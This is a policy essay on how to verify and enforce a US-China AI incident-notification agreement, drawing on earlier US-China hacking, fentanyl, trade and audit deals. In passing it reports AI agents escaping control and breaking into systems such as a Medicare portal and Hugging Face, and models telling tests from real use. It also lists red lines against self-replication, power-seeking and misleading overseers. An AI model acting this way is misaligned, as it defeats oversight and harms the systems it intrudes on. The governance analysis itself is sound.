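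An export check shows where a machine is but little about what it does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests adding video tours of data centres, audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer, and comparisons between a buyer's business and the work it claims to do. A small chemical firm with 5,000 AI chips, for example, would invite questions. The paper proposes using export controls to test methods that a broader AI agreement could adopt later. This makes technical sense but is politically risky, because Chinese officials may come to associate AI inspections with American efforts to deny China chips.

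### How much of this a modest agreement needs

The R Street Institute thinks that cheating would be invisible and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a count of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does not correspond to its abilities. It is right about parameters. Chips and electricity are closer to tonnage because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but a chip count does not show what the chips trained. For limits on development, the claim that cheating would be invisible is roughly correct today. Whether it will still be correct in five years depends on research that has barely begun.

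The claim is much weaker against a duty to test. Baker and colleagues note that a rule requiring a company to do something needs fewer checks than a ban, because inspectors only have to confirm what the company says it did, rather than search the country for hidden chips. A developer could hand over a fingerprint of its model and of the test results on the day of the test. Inspectors could later check the released model against the fingerprint and repeat a random selection of the questions. They would keep some questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The model might still have a hidden ability, but the inspectors would know that the test had taken place.

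Notification falls between the two. A government can see whether the other side's notice arrives. But to check that no notice is missing, it must show that nobody concealed an incident, which is the kind of negative claim that makes bans so hard to verify. It helps that a break-in has a victim, who may discover it independently. If American companies traced ten break-ins to Chinese AI agents in a year and Beijing had reported seven of them, Washington could estimate that Beijing was reporting about 70 per cent of such cases. The estimate would be too high if Beijing mainly reported incidents it expected the victims to discover anyway. It would also miss accidents inside a laboratory, which the illustrative clause doesn't cover.

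The two countries could check compliance without putting foreign inspectors in data centres. Each national office could keep a numbered record of the reports that companies send it and give its counterpart a cryptographic fingerprint of that record every week. If the US office later asked about an attack in March, the Chinese office could show it part of that month's record, and the US office could use the fingerprint to detect any later change. An office could still leave a report out from the start, but the company that sent it would have a receipt, so the office could hide the report only if the company also kept quiet.

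Even good checks will often produce suspicion rather than proof. A hospital in Ohio might trace an intrusion to a server in Shanghai that an American criminal had rented. For such cases, Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification and then, if necessary, investigating the company or site more closely. They also cite studies of arms control that found a permanent commission of experts valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972, and it met in private to discuss concerns such as an unexplained radar or a missile silo that looked too large. An AI commission could start with the missing notices, and its members would need to be able to read server logs.

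## Providing for a breach: what four US-China agreements show

If a joint commission examined a missing notice and the two governments still disagreed, nobody could overrule either of them. The International Court of Justice hears a case only when both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling against it. The United States has blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to take new cases since December 2019.

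The consequences of a breach therefore have to come from somewhere else. A country can punish its companies under its own law. The injured government can stop doing its part, or take away something the other side values, such as market access. If the agreement is a treaty, international law lets the injured government suspend it after a serious breach and take proportionate countermeasures that would normally be illegal. The injured government doesn't gain these rights from a breach of a non-binding memorandum.

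A consequence deters a calculating cheat only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from cheating. If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding an illegal training run, the loss must be more than four times the gain. Governments can rarely put numbers on these quantities, but the comparison helps explain what happened to four earlier US-China agreements, on hacking, fentanyl, trade and auditing.

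### Commercial hacking, 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and that a hotline would handle disputes about those requests (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). The text contained no penalty for a breach. Obama called the pledge a "common understanding" while threatening sanctions against Chinese hackers (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015).

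Obama could make that threat because of American law. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in April 2015 he had signed an order that let officials freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks. China published no rule to carry out its half of the pledge, and some of the hackers worked for the state.

The best public figures came from FireEye, an American security firm. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the networks of American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Based on such figures, Reuters'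 *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it to several causes: Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, researchers were publicly exposing Chinese operations, and the US government had started to bring charges and threaten sanctions. FireEye's Kevin Mandia thought all of these had contributed, along with the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. A US official quoted in the same article was not yet ready to say that China was complying fully.

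The figures are also a poor measure of compliance. FireEye counted every break-in it could see, including ordinary spying on governments, which the pledge allowed. Hackers who had become better at hiding would have dropped out of the count. FireEye also found groups stealing things like navigation technology, which could help either a navy or a company, so even a complete list of thefts wouldn't have shown which ones broke the pledge.

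In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with working for APT10, a hacking group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into firms that store and manage other companies' data, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). The Justice Department's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) also lists statements by Australia, Japan, Sweden and others.

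Little else happened to China as a direct result. Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens, so the two men were unlikely to stand trial in the United States. The United States held off on sanctions against those who had benefited from the thefts, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018). Trump's first tariffs on China, which began that July, were based partly on a finding about commercial hacking, but also on complaints about technology transfer, licensing and investment, so Beijing could not have ended them just by stopping the hackers.

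### Fentanyl, 2018 to 2026

Xi promised Trump in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018 that China would control fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. China already had fentanyl and about two dozen similar drugs on its list of controlled drugs. Chemists got around the list by slightly changing a molecule and selling the new substance, which stayed legal until officials added it.

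On 1 April 2019 three Chinese agencies announced a rule that covered the whole fentanyl family by describing its chemical structure. It took effect on 1 May, five months after Xi made the promise at dinner. Chinese police and courts could then enforce the rule, with penalties up to death for trafficking. In November 2019 a court in Hebei province convicted nine people of smuggling fentanyl to the United States, in a case that began with an American tip. Police had arrested them before the rule existed, so the case is better evidence of cooperation than of the rule's effect.

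No joint body checked compliance, but American customs officers could see what arrived in the post. US officials later reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China had almost stopped. By that measure China kept its promise, but the trade shifted to Mexico. Chinese companies sold precursors (the chemicals from which fentanyl is made) to Mexican criminal groups, which finished making the drug and took it over the border. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, before falling sharply in 2024. The deaths had many causes, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the Chinese rule.

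Washington has since tried rewards and penalties over the precursors. In November 2023 it took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List, and China resumed the drug cooperation it had suspended in 2022. China put controls on three precursors in September 2024. Trump then imposed a 10 per cent tariff over fentanyl in February 2025 and doubled it in March. China retaliated against American farm goods, but it also put controls on two more precursors in July. After the two presidents met in South Korea that October, Trump halved the tariff, and in November China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

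The tariff may have worked, though China had tightened its rules before the United States imposed it. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs then removed the tariff's legal basis, regardless of what China was doing about the chemicals.

### The trade deal of 2020

Phase One, the trade agreement that Trump signed with Vice Premier Liu He on 15 January 2020, had a chapter on disputes. A complaint would go first to a designated official, then to a deputy minister, and finally to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they couldn't agree, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations or impose a proportionate remedy, such as a tariff. The other side could not retaliate if it thought the complaining side had acted in good faith, and if it thought otherwise, it could only withdraw from the agreement.

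Under the chapter, each government decided for itself whether the other was in breach, with no neutral judge. This made the process quick, with a remedy available after about three months, but it also meant that a serious dispute could easily end the whole agreement.

China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of about $500 billion. Anyone could check its purchases in the trade statistics. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who did so every month, found that China had bought less than 60 per cent of the total and none of the extra $200 billion.

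The pandemic was partly to blame, and so was the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, which stopped China from buying aircraft. But the target was also badly suited to enforcement. Purchases depend on prices, harvests and the plans of thousands of companies, and no Chinese law required any particular company to buy anything. The United States had kept most of its existing tariffs on China, so it had already used much of its leverage. It never imposed a remedy under the dispute chapter. The Trade Representative didn't open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

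China did better on the parts of the deal that called for new rules. In October 2020 it amended its patent law to add longer terms for some drug patents and a way to settle disputes over generic medicines early. By the US government's count, it also carried out 50 of 57 technical commitments on agriculture. A ministry could do these things by changing a regulation, but it could not make Chinese demand for natural gas rise on schedule.

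### Inspections of Chinese auditors, 2022

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China obstructed its inspections. Chinese law required companies to keep their records in China, and secrecy rules limited what foreigners could see, as The Accountant explained. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and then negotiated for years without solving the problem, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022).

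In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that traded on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. According to a notice reproduced by Justia (2021), the Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting "completely". After such findings in three consecutive years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, would have to ban trading in the affected companies. Congress later cut this to two years.

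The PCAOB made its first finding against China in 2021. About 200 companies faced delisting, according to The National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol* (2022), and Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) put the value of the securities at about $1.5 trillion. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule under which its own officials had to lead inspections of such companies on Chinese soil. On 26 August it signed a protocol with the PCAOB, along with the finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the main terms:

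- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need.
- They can interview anyone who worked on the audits.

China's regulator described the protocol slightly differently, saying that the papers would come through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. The two governments had again announced different versions of one agreement, but this one would soon be tested.

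More than 30 American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. TMTPost reported that they chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm without asking Chinese officials. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that the board said only the leverage the Act had given it made this possible. China put its revised secrecy rule into force the following March, after the first inspections.

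The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and in three of the four by PwC. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because employees had shared answers to internal training tests. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm that had worked on Luckin Coffee, and imposed a $75,000 fine (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

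Access seems to have continued into 2026, since the PCAOB has apparently made no new finding against China, but it is less certain than before. Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The SEC (2026) also cut the PCAOB's budget for the year by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. The Act threatens a penalty only if inspectors notice an obstruction, so a smaller or more trusting PCAOB would weaken the agreement even if its text stayed the same.

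China had also reduced what the inspectors could examine. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing costs and low trading volumes. Beijing may well have preferred to remove its most sensitive companies before any American could ask for their papers.

### Which promises changed conduct

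| | Hacking (2015) | Fentanyl (2018) | Phase One (2020) | Audits (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What China promised | No theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Control of all fentanyl-type drugs | $200 billion of extra purchases; new rules on patents, farm goods and finance | Complete access for American inspectors |
| Domestic instrument | US sanctions and criminal law; no published Chinese rule | A Chinese drug regulation | US trade law; Chinese rules for some parts, none for purchases | The US delisting statute; a revised Chinese secrecy rule |
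| Who checked | Security companies and US intelligence | Customs officers and police | Anyone with the trade statistics | The PCAOB's own inspectors |
| What followed a breach | Charges and public blame | Chinese prosecutions; American tariffs over precursors from 2025 | No remedy under the deal; an investigation in 2025 | Fines for audit firms; a new finding if access stops |
| What the numbers show | A fall of about 90 per cent that began before the pledge | Direct shipments almost stopped, while precursor sales continued | Under 60 per cent of the purchase target | Access after more than ten years without it |

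Four cases are too few to prove much, and the agreements differed in almost every way. The audit case is the most persuasive because the two countries had already tried to solve the same problem with a memorandum in 2013 and failed, so the two attempts can be compared. The obvious change by 2022 was the statute, but Chinese technology shares had also fallen a long way by then, which gave Beijing another reason to reassure foreign investors.

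The delisting statute also made a breach easy to prove. The United States only had to show that inspectors couldn't look at a Chinese company's books, not that the company had falsified them, and the inspectors would know at once if they were blocked. The chance of exposure was therefore close to 100 per cent, so by the earlier arithmetic the loss didn't have to be several times the gain. American export checks in China work the same way, since a company goes on a list when nobody arranges the visit. A breach of the hacking pledge was far harder to prove, because the United States had to show what a thief had intended.

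Being able to detect a breach wasn't enough. Phase One was the easiest of the four agreements to monitor, yet China completely missed its purchase target. American officials had a remedy, but using it was a choice that risked ending the agreement and losing sales for American farmers. In the delisting statute, Congress had made that choice in advance, so Beijing had less reason to doubt that the SEC would follow the law than that a president would end his own trade deal.

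It also helped when China could comply by changing a rule. The drug regulation, the patent amendments and the secrecy revision each required a decision by a small number of officials, while the purchases required many people to do something they might not want to. The hacking pledge was perhaps in between, since Xi could order military hackers to stop but had less control over contractors and over officers who sold stolen secrets on the side.

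### How far the lessons carry over

The lesson about proof seems to carry over best to AI. Washington will rarely be able to prove that a Chinese laboratory hid an accident, but it can easily tell whether Beijing answered a question within 24 hours or produced records that match the fingerprint it sent in March. If the consequence follows from an unanswered question rather than a hidden accident, the accuser doesn't have to reveal a spy or prove intent. A government could still answer promptly and lie, as an audit firm could show inspectors false papers, but lying is riskier than silence because the victim's records or a whistleblower might later contradict the answer.

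The lesson about rules also applies to AI. A regulator can write down and enforce "Report an unauthorised entry within 72 hours", but "Keep AI under human control" is more like a purchase target because it describes a result that no single office can deliver.

The fentanyl case suggests that developers would move towards whatever the rule leaves out. If the rule named particular models, a company could rename one. If it covered only developers in China, a company could run its riskier tests through a subsidiary in Singapore. Chinese drug agencies dealt with the renaming problem by describing a family of molecules, and the illustrative notification clause similarly describes what an AI system did instead of listing systems. Preventing the use of foreign subsidiaries would require a rule that covers them too.

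Threatening to delist companies from American exchanges would mostly not work for an AI agreement, because several of the most important Chinese AI companies aren't listed there. DeepSeek is privately owned, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, does trade in New York, so a ban would hurt it, though less than in 2022 because it now also has a primary listing in Hong Kong.

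Washington may also weaken the threat of delisting by using it for other purposes. In July 2026 two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to consider keeping companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies out of American markets, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets*. They cited the delisting statute as one of the powers the SEC could use. If a company expects to lose its listing whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to cooperate with inspectors or report its accidents.

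The bigger problem is that only Washington could use delisting as a threat, because Chinese companies wanted American capital and American companies had no similar need for a Shanghai listing. An AI agreement has to give Beijing some recourse as well. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing can't threaten to revoke their business licences.

### What either side could withhold

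A government could respond to a breach by suspending its own part of the exchange. This needs no new law and is clearly proportionate, but it would put little pressure on a government that prefers silence. If Beijing had already stopped sending notices, it might be glad to stop receiving questions too. Suspension could also hurt the government that uses it. If the United States stopped warning China about runaway agents, such an agent might do more damage in China and then spread back to American networks. Emergency warnings should therefore continue whatever happens. A government could suspend technical visits and stop sharing its testing methods and detailed accounts of past incidents without making an emergency worse.

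Restricting market access puts the pressure on companies. The CAC already controls access for AI services in China, and the US Commerce Department can ban foreign software it considers a security risk, as it did in 2024 with antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on one developer's AI services would give that developer a reason to press its own government for an answer, as happened with the export checks. But a ban would have little effect on models with published weights, because Americans have already downloaded them and the developer may earn nothing from them.

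Export licences are the most powerful option and the hardest to keep from escalating. The Commerce Department could put a laboratory that concealed an incident on the Entity List and cut it off from American chips and software. China could delay licences for the rare earths that American manufacturers need. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Within weeks each had agreed to suspend its new measures for a year. A dispute about a late incident notice could set off the same sequence, and the officials who settled it would be more concerned with the supply of rare earth magnets than with AI safety.

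Public attribution, in which a government openly names the country or company responsible, is quick and easy. It may have helped to reduce Chinese hacking before 2015, but the allied statements of 2018 brought no sanctions. It would probably work better on a company that sells to foreign hospitals and banks than on an intelligence service. Public attribution would be difficult for AI because the illustrative clause forbids a government to publish the notices it receives. An exception could let the government announce that a question had gone unanswered without revealing the contents of any notice.

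### The case against trade penalties

A penalty can discourage the reports that the channel exists to collect. In November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for being good at detecting variants. If China reported a runaway AI agent and the United States responded with chip restrictions, China would probably not report the next one.

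American aviation shows a way to reduce this problem. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot sends the report within ten days and the violation was not deliberate or criminal, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The same principle would waive penalties for any AI accident that a company reports on time, and keep them for concealment.

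That answers only part of the objection. Once tariffs are the penalty for a breach, the trade officials who lead the dialogue will be tempted to bargain over whether one happened. A president might overlook a hidden accident to secure soybean sales, or exaggerate a late notice to justify raising tariffs. The fentanyl tariff gives this worry some support, because it was never quite clear what China had to do to end it.

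If safety promises come with trade penalties, each country's lawyers will also advise it to promise as little as possible. A government that adopts a rule to avoid a tariff may do only what it must to avoid the tariff, as with the safety concessions that Sheehan distrusts.

The opposing argument is that softer consequences have a poor record, since China opened its audit firms to US inspection only under the threat of delisting. Anyone who rejects all economic penalties has to explain why a government would reveal something embarrassing without them. Each government has some reason to send incident notices, since it wants to receive the other's. It has hardly any reason to reveal that it broke limits on training, because the gain from cheating could be very large.

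Unlike a general tariff, the audit threat was limited to the companies and the violation concerned, and it would end once inspectors had access. A ban on one developer's services would have the same limits. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a president would also need another statute to support a general tariff. It seems sensible to rule out tariffs and allow narrow measures against a company that benefits from the concealment.

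### A breach paragraph for the notification clause

The illustrative clause has seven paragraphs so far and none on breach. An eighth could work as follows.

1. If a developer conceals or delays a report, its own government investigates and sends the result to the other government within 90 days. If that government has applied its published penalty, the matter ends there.
2. A government is itself in breach if its office leaves a question unanswered for 24 hours, fails to pass on a report, or never applies the penalty.
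3. The joint commission meets within 14 days of a complaint. The accused government must show it the relevant part of its numbered record of company reports.
4. If the government has not done so 30 days after the complaint, the other may suspend technical exchanges and announce that its question remains unanswered. Both sides keep sending emergency warnings.
5. After 60 days, the complaining government may also bar the developer concerned from selling AI services in its market.
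6. All these measures end when the records arrive. Neither government may use tariffs, chip controls or rare-earth licences in response, and an accident that the developer and its government reported on time has no consequences under this paragraph.

Suppose the hospital in Ohio traces its intruder to a Shanghai company on 1 March, and the American office asks CNCERT/CC about it the same day but gets no answer. The United States complains on 2 March, the commission meets by 16 March, and on 1 April the United States may announce that China has not replied. If the records still haven't come by 1 May, the Shanghai company loses its American customers. The United States never has to prove that the company knew about the intrusion, but it does have to wait two months, so the emergency warnings can't depend on this procedure.

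On the American side, OpenAI's late report on the Australian Medicare portal would have breached the full clause. The United States would have had to fine OpenAI and tell Beijing, after which China would have had no further complaint. If Washington had done nothing, China could have gone to the commission and suspended technical exchanges, but the fifth step would have been useless against OpenAI because it had no Chinese customers.

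To even this out, each country's law could make a developer that conceals a break-in pay the foreign owner of the system a fixed multiple of the damage, whether or not the developer does business in the owner's country. The owner would have to sue in the developer's home courts. A Chinese hospital could probably win such a case against OpenAI in California, but an American hospital would have less confidence in a Shanghai court, especially if the defendant were a company that the Party regards as a national champion.

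## Winning acceptance from safety researchers, laboratories and other countries

Bessent and He Lifeng could settle the notification clause between themselves, but an engineer at OpenAI or in a Shanghai laboratory will be the one to notice a runaway AI agent. That engineer has to decide whether an odd log entry is worth reporting. Someone else has to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what the two governments think it does. The agent may also break into a computer in a third country, as OpenAI's did when it entered the Australian Medicare portal.

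The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, laboratory staff and institutes, in many countries, who study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. It has no seat in the talks, and nobody can sign on its behalf. Its members disagree, so no outcome will please them all. A practical standard is to call an outcome acceptable if enough of the people it depends on, including some who want much more, would help carry it out and defend it in public.

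They can legally withhold that help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed him publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A laboratory can replace one researcher, but a reporting duty relies on employees volunteering awkward facts, and they are less likely to do so for a scheme they think is only for show.

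### What researchers and laboratory staff have asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists that began in 2023, have produced the most detailed demands with both Western and Chinese names behind them. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories, along with the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and an Anthropic researcher. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would forbid any AI system that:

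- can copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped with it;
- tries to gain undue power or influence;
- substantially helps anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Most of these lines concern a system's capabilities, whereas the notification clause covers incidents that have already happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may already have crossed the cyberattack line, depending on how one counts the harm. Under the clause, Beijing would have learned of the attack, but OpenAI could still have built the agents. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs, and to allow AI products into global markets only if they came from countries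 whose rules had passed an international audit. At a later meeting in Venice, they called for incident reporting and for requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the lines (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*).

Their latest statement is narrower. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, reports that the group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 to discuss AI-enabled attacks. The signatories warned that unskilled non-state groups would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and asked governments to coordinate against this and against biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bessent has suggested similar subjects for the dialogue, so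 a modest deal would satisfy more of the London statement than of the Beijing one.

Two other documents are more useful to negotiators as common ground than as lists of demands. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 sets research priorities in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Its contributors included people from American laboratories and Chinese universities. It argues that competitors can share some safety research out of self-interest, as aircraft makers do. A similar argument supports exchanging testing practices.

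The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The US government declined to back it, although it had supported the previous edition. Chinese experts still use it. Xiao, for example, would organise the dialogue around its three groups of risks, which are misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. One finding, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), matters for any promise to test models. Reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

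The biggest statement from inside the laboratories is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of late July 2026. Its 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a rough count that puts the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, says the signatories came from the major Western laboratories, so the letter is not evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek think.

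The letter also isn't a very precise guide to what its signatories think. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before Washington intervenes. OpenAI's Leo Gao, by contrast, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for people with such different views to sign. A negotiator could cite the letter as support for building verification tools, but not for any particular limit on training.

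### Whether a small deal helps or distracts

Some experts would accept a small deal for now. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan again argued for technical exchanges without binding limits. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis rejected an arms-control approach at this stage, saying the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such talks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called for the talks to explore pacing as well as define urgent safety concerns and share research.

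Others have asked for far more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They accept that this would mean giving up some useful AI and America's lead. The Future of Life Institute's open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. VOA reported that, after the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause and a ban.

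The last column of the table is inferred from these demands, because hardly any of these people have commented on a specific notification clause.

| What they want | Who has asked for it | Likely view of notification and shared testing |
|---|---|---|
| Practical exchanges without binding limits | Sheehan and Lewis | Welcome, if the duties stay light |
| Tools for slowing down later | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier"; Center for American Progress | Welcome as a first step |
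| Red lines with enforcement | IDAIS; *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Useful but incomplete |
| A halt before superintelligence | Scher and colleagues; Ansari | Inadequate |

The people in the bottom row object that governments may sign something small and then feel they have dealt with the problem, though they wouldn't necessarily oppose incident notices themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and called it "still softpedaling", in the extracts that thezvi published.

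The history of nuclear testing gives this objection some support. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout and public protest decreased, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban was not ready for signature until 1996.

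A pause in training would also need much of what a notification clause requires: government offices that respond to each other, shared definitions and laboratories with a legal duty to report. Governments that can't handle a late notice about a Medicare portal are unlikely to manage a pause. The practical answer is to sign the small deal and describe it accurately. If Bessent presented an incident channel as proof that the two countries had AI under control, he would lose the support of many of the researchers he needs.

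### What Chinese experts want

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, surveyed Chinese commentary around the May 2026 summit in its newsletter AI Safety in China. The commentators mostly work at state universities and institutes, and their views are not government policy, but they help shape the debate in Beijing.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept reciprocal incident reporting but wants it limited to serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her warning reflects the position Beijing took in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. An American proposal to limit training can easily look like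 an attempt to deny China that right in the name of safety.

The suspicion has some basis. Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models, and that Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came surprisingly close to the best American models. But China has done much the same. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Xiao criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

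Xiao also gives a security reason to value openness. She says an open-source model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. A deal that made such models harder to obtain could therefore weaken defenders too.

The illustrative clause already bars a government from using a notice as grounds for sanctions. To address the Chinese concern, the two sides would have to extend that protection to shared test results, so that a Shanghai institute could admit a weakness in a Chinese model without the United States using it to justify a ban. Xiao would also like Washington to avoid new restrictions just before a round of talks. That is harder to promise, because several American agencies can impose restrictions and some take no part in the dialogue.

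Some Chinese experts want more ambitious commitments. Concordia AI's chief executive called for urgent agreement on international red lines at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including a speech to the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is looking for signs that Beijing would accept a halt, but a general sentence in a speech is weak evidence of that.

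The overlap in ordinary policy documents is better established. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese texts line by line and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the texts in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI.

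### Countries outside the room

China officially wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Its Foreign Ministry repeated this on 28 September, three days after the summit, while calling the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", Yeni Şafak reported. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. A text would therefore fail in Washington if it gave the UN authority over incident reports, and would embarrass Beijing if it gave the UN no role at all.

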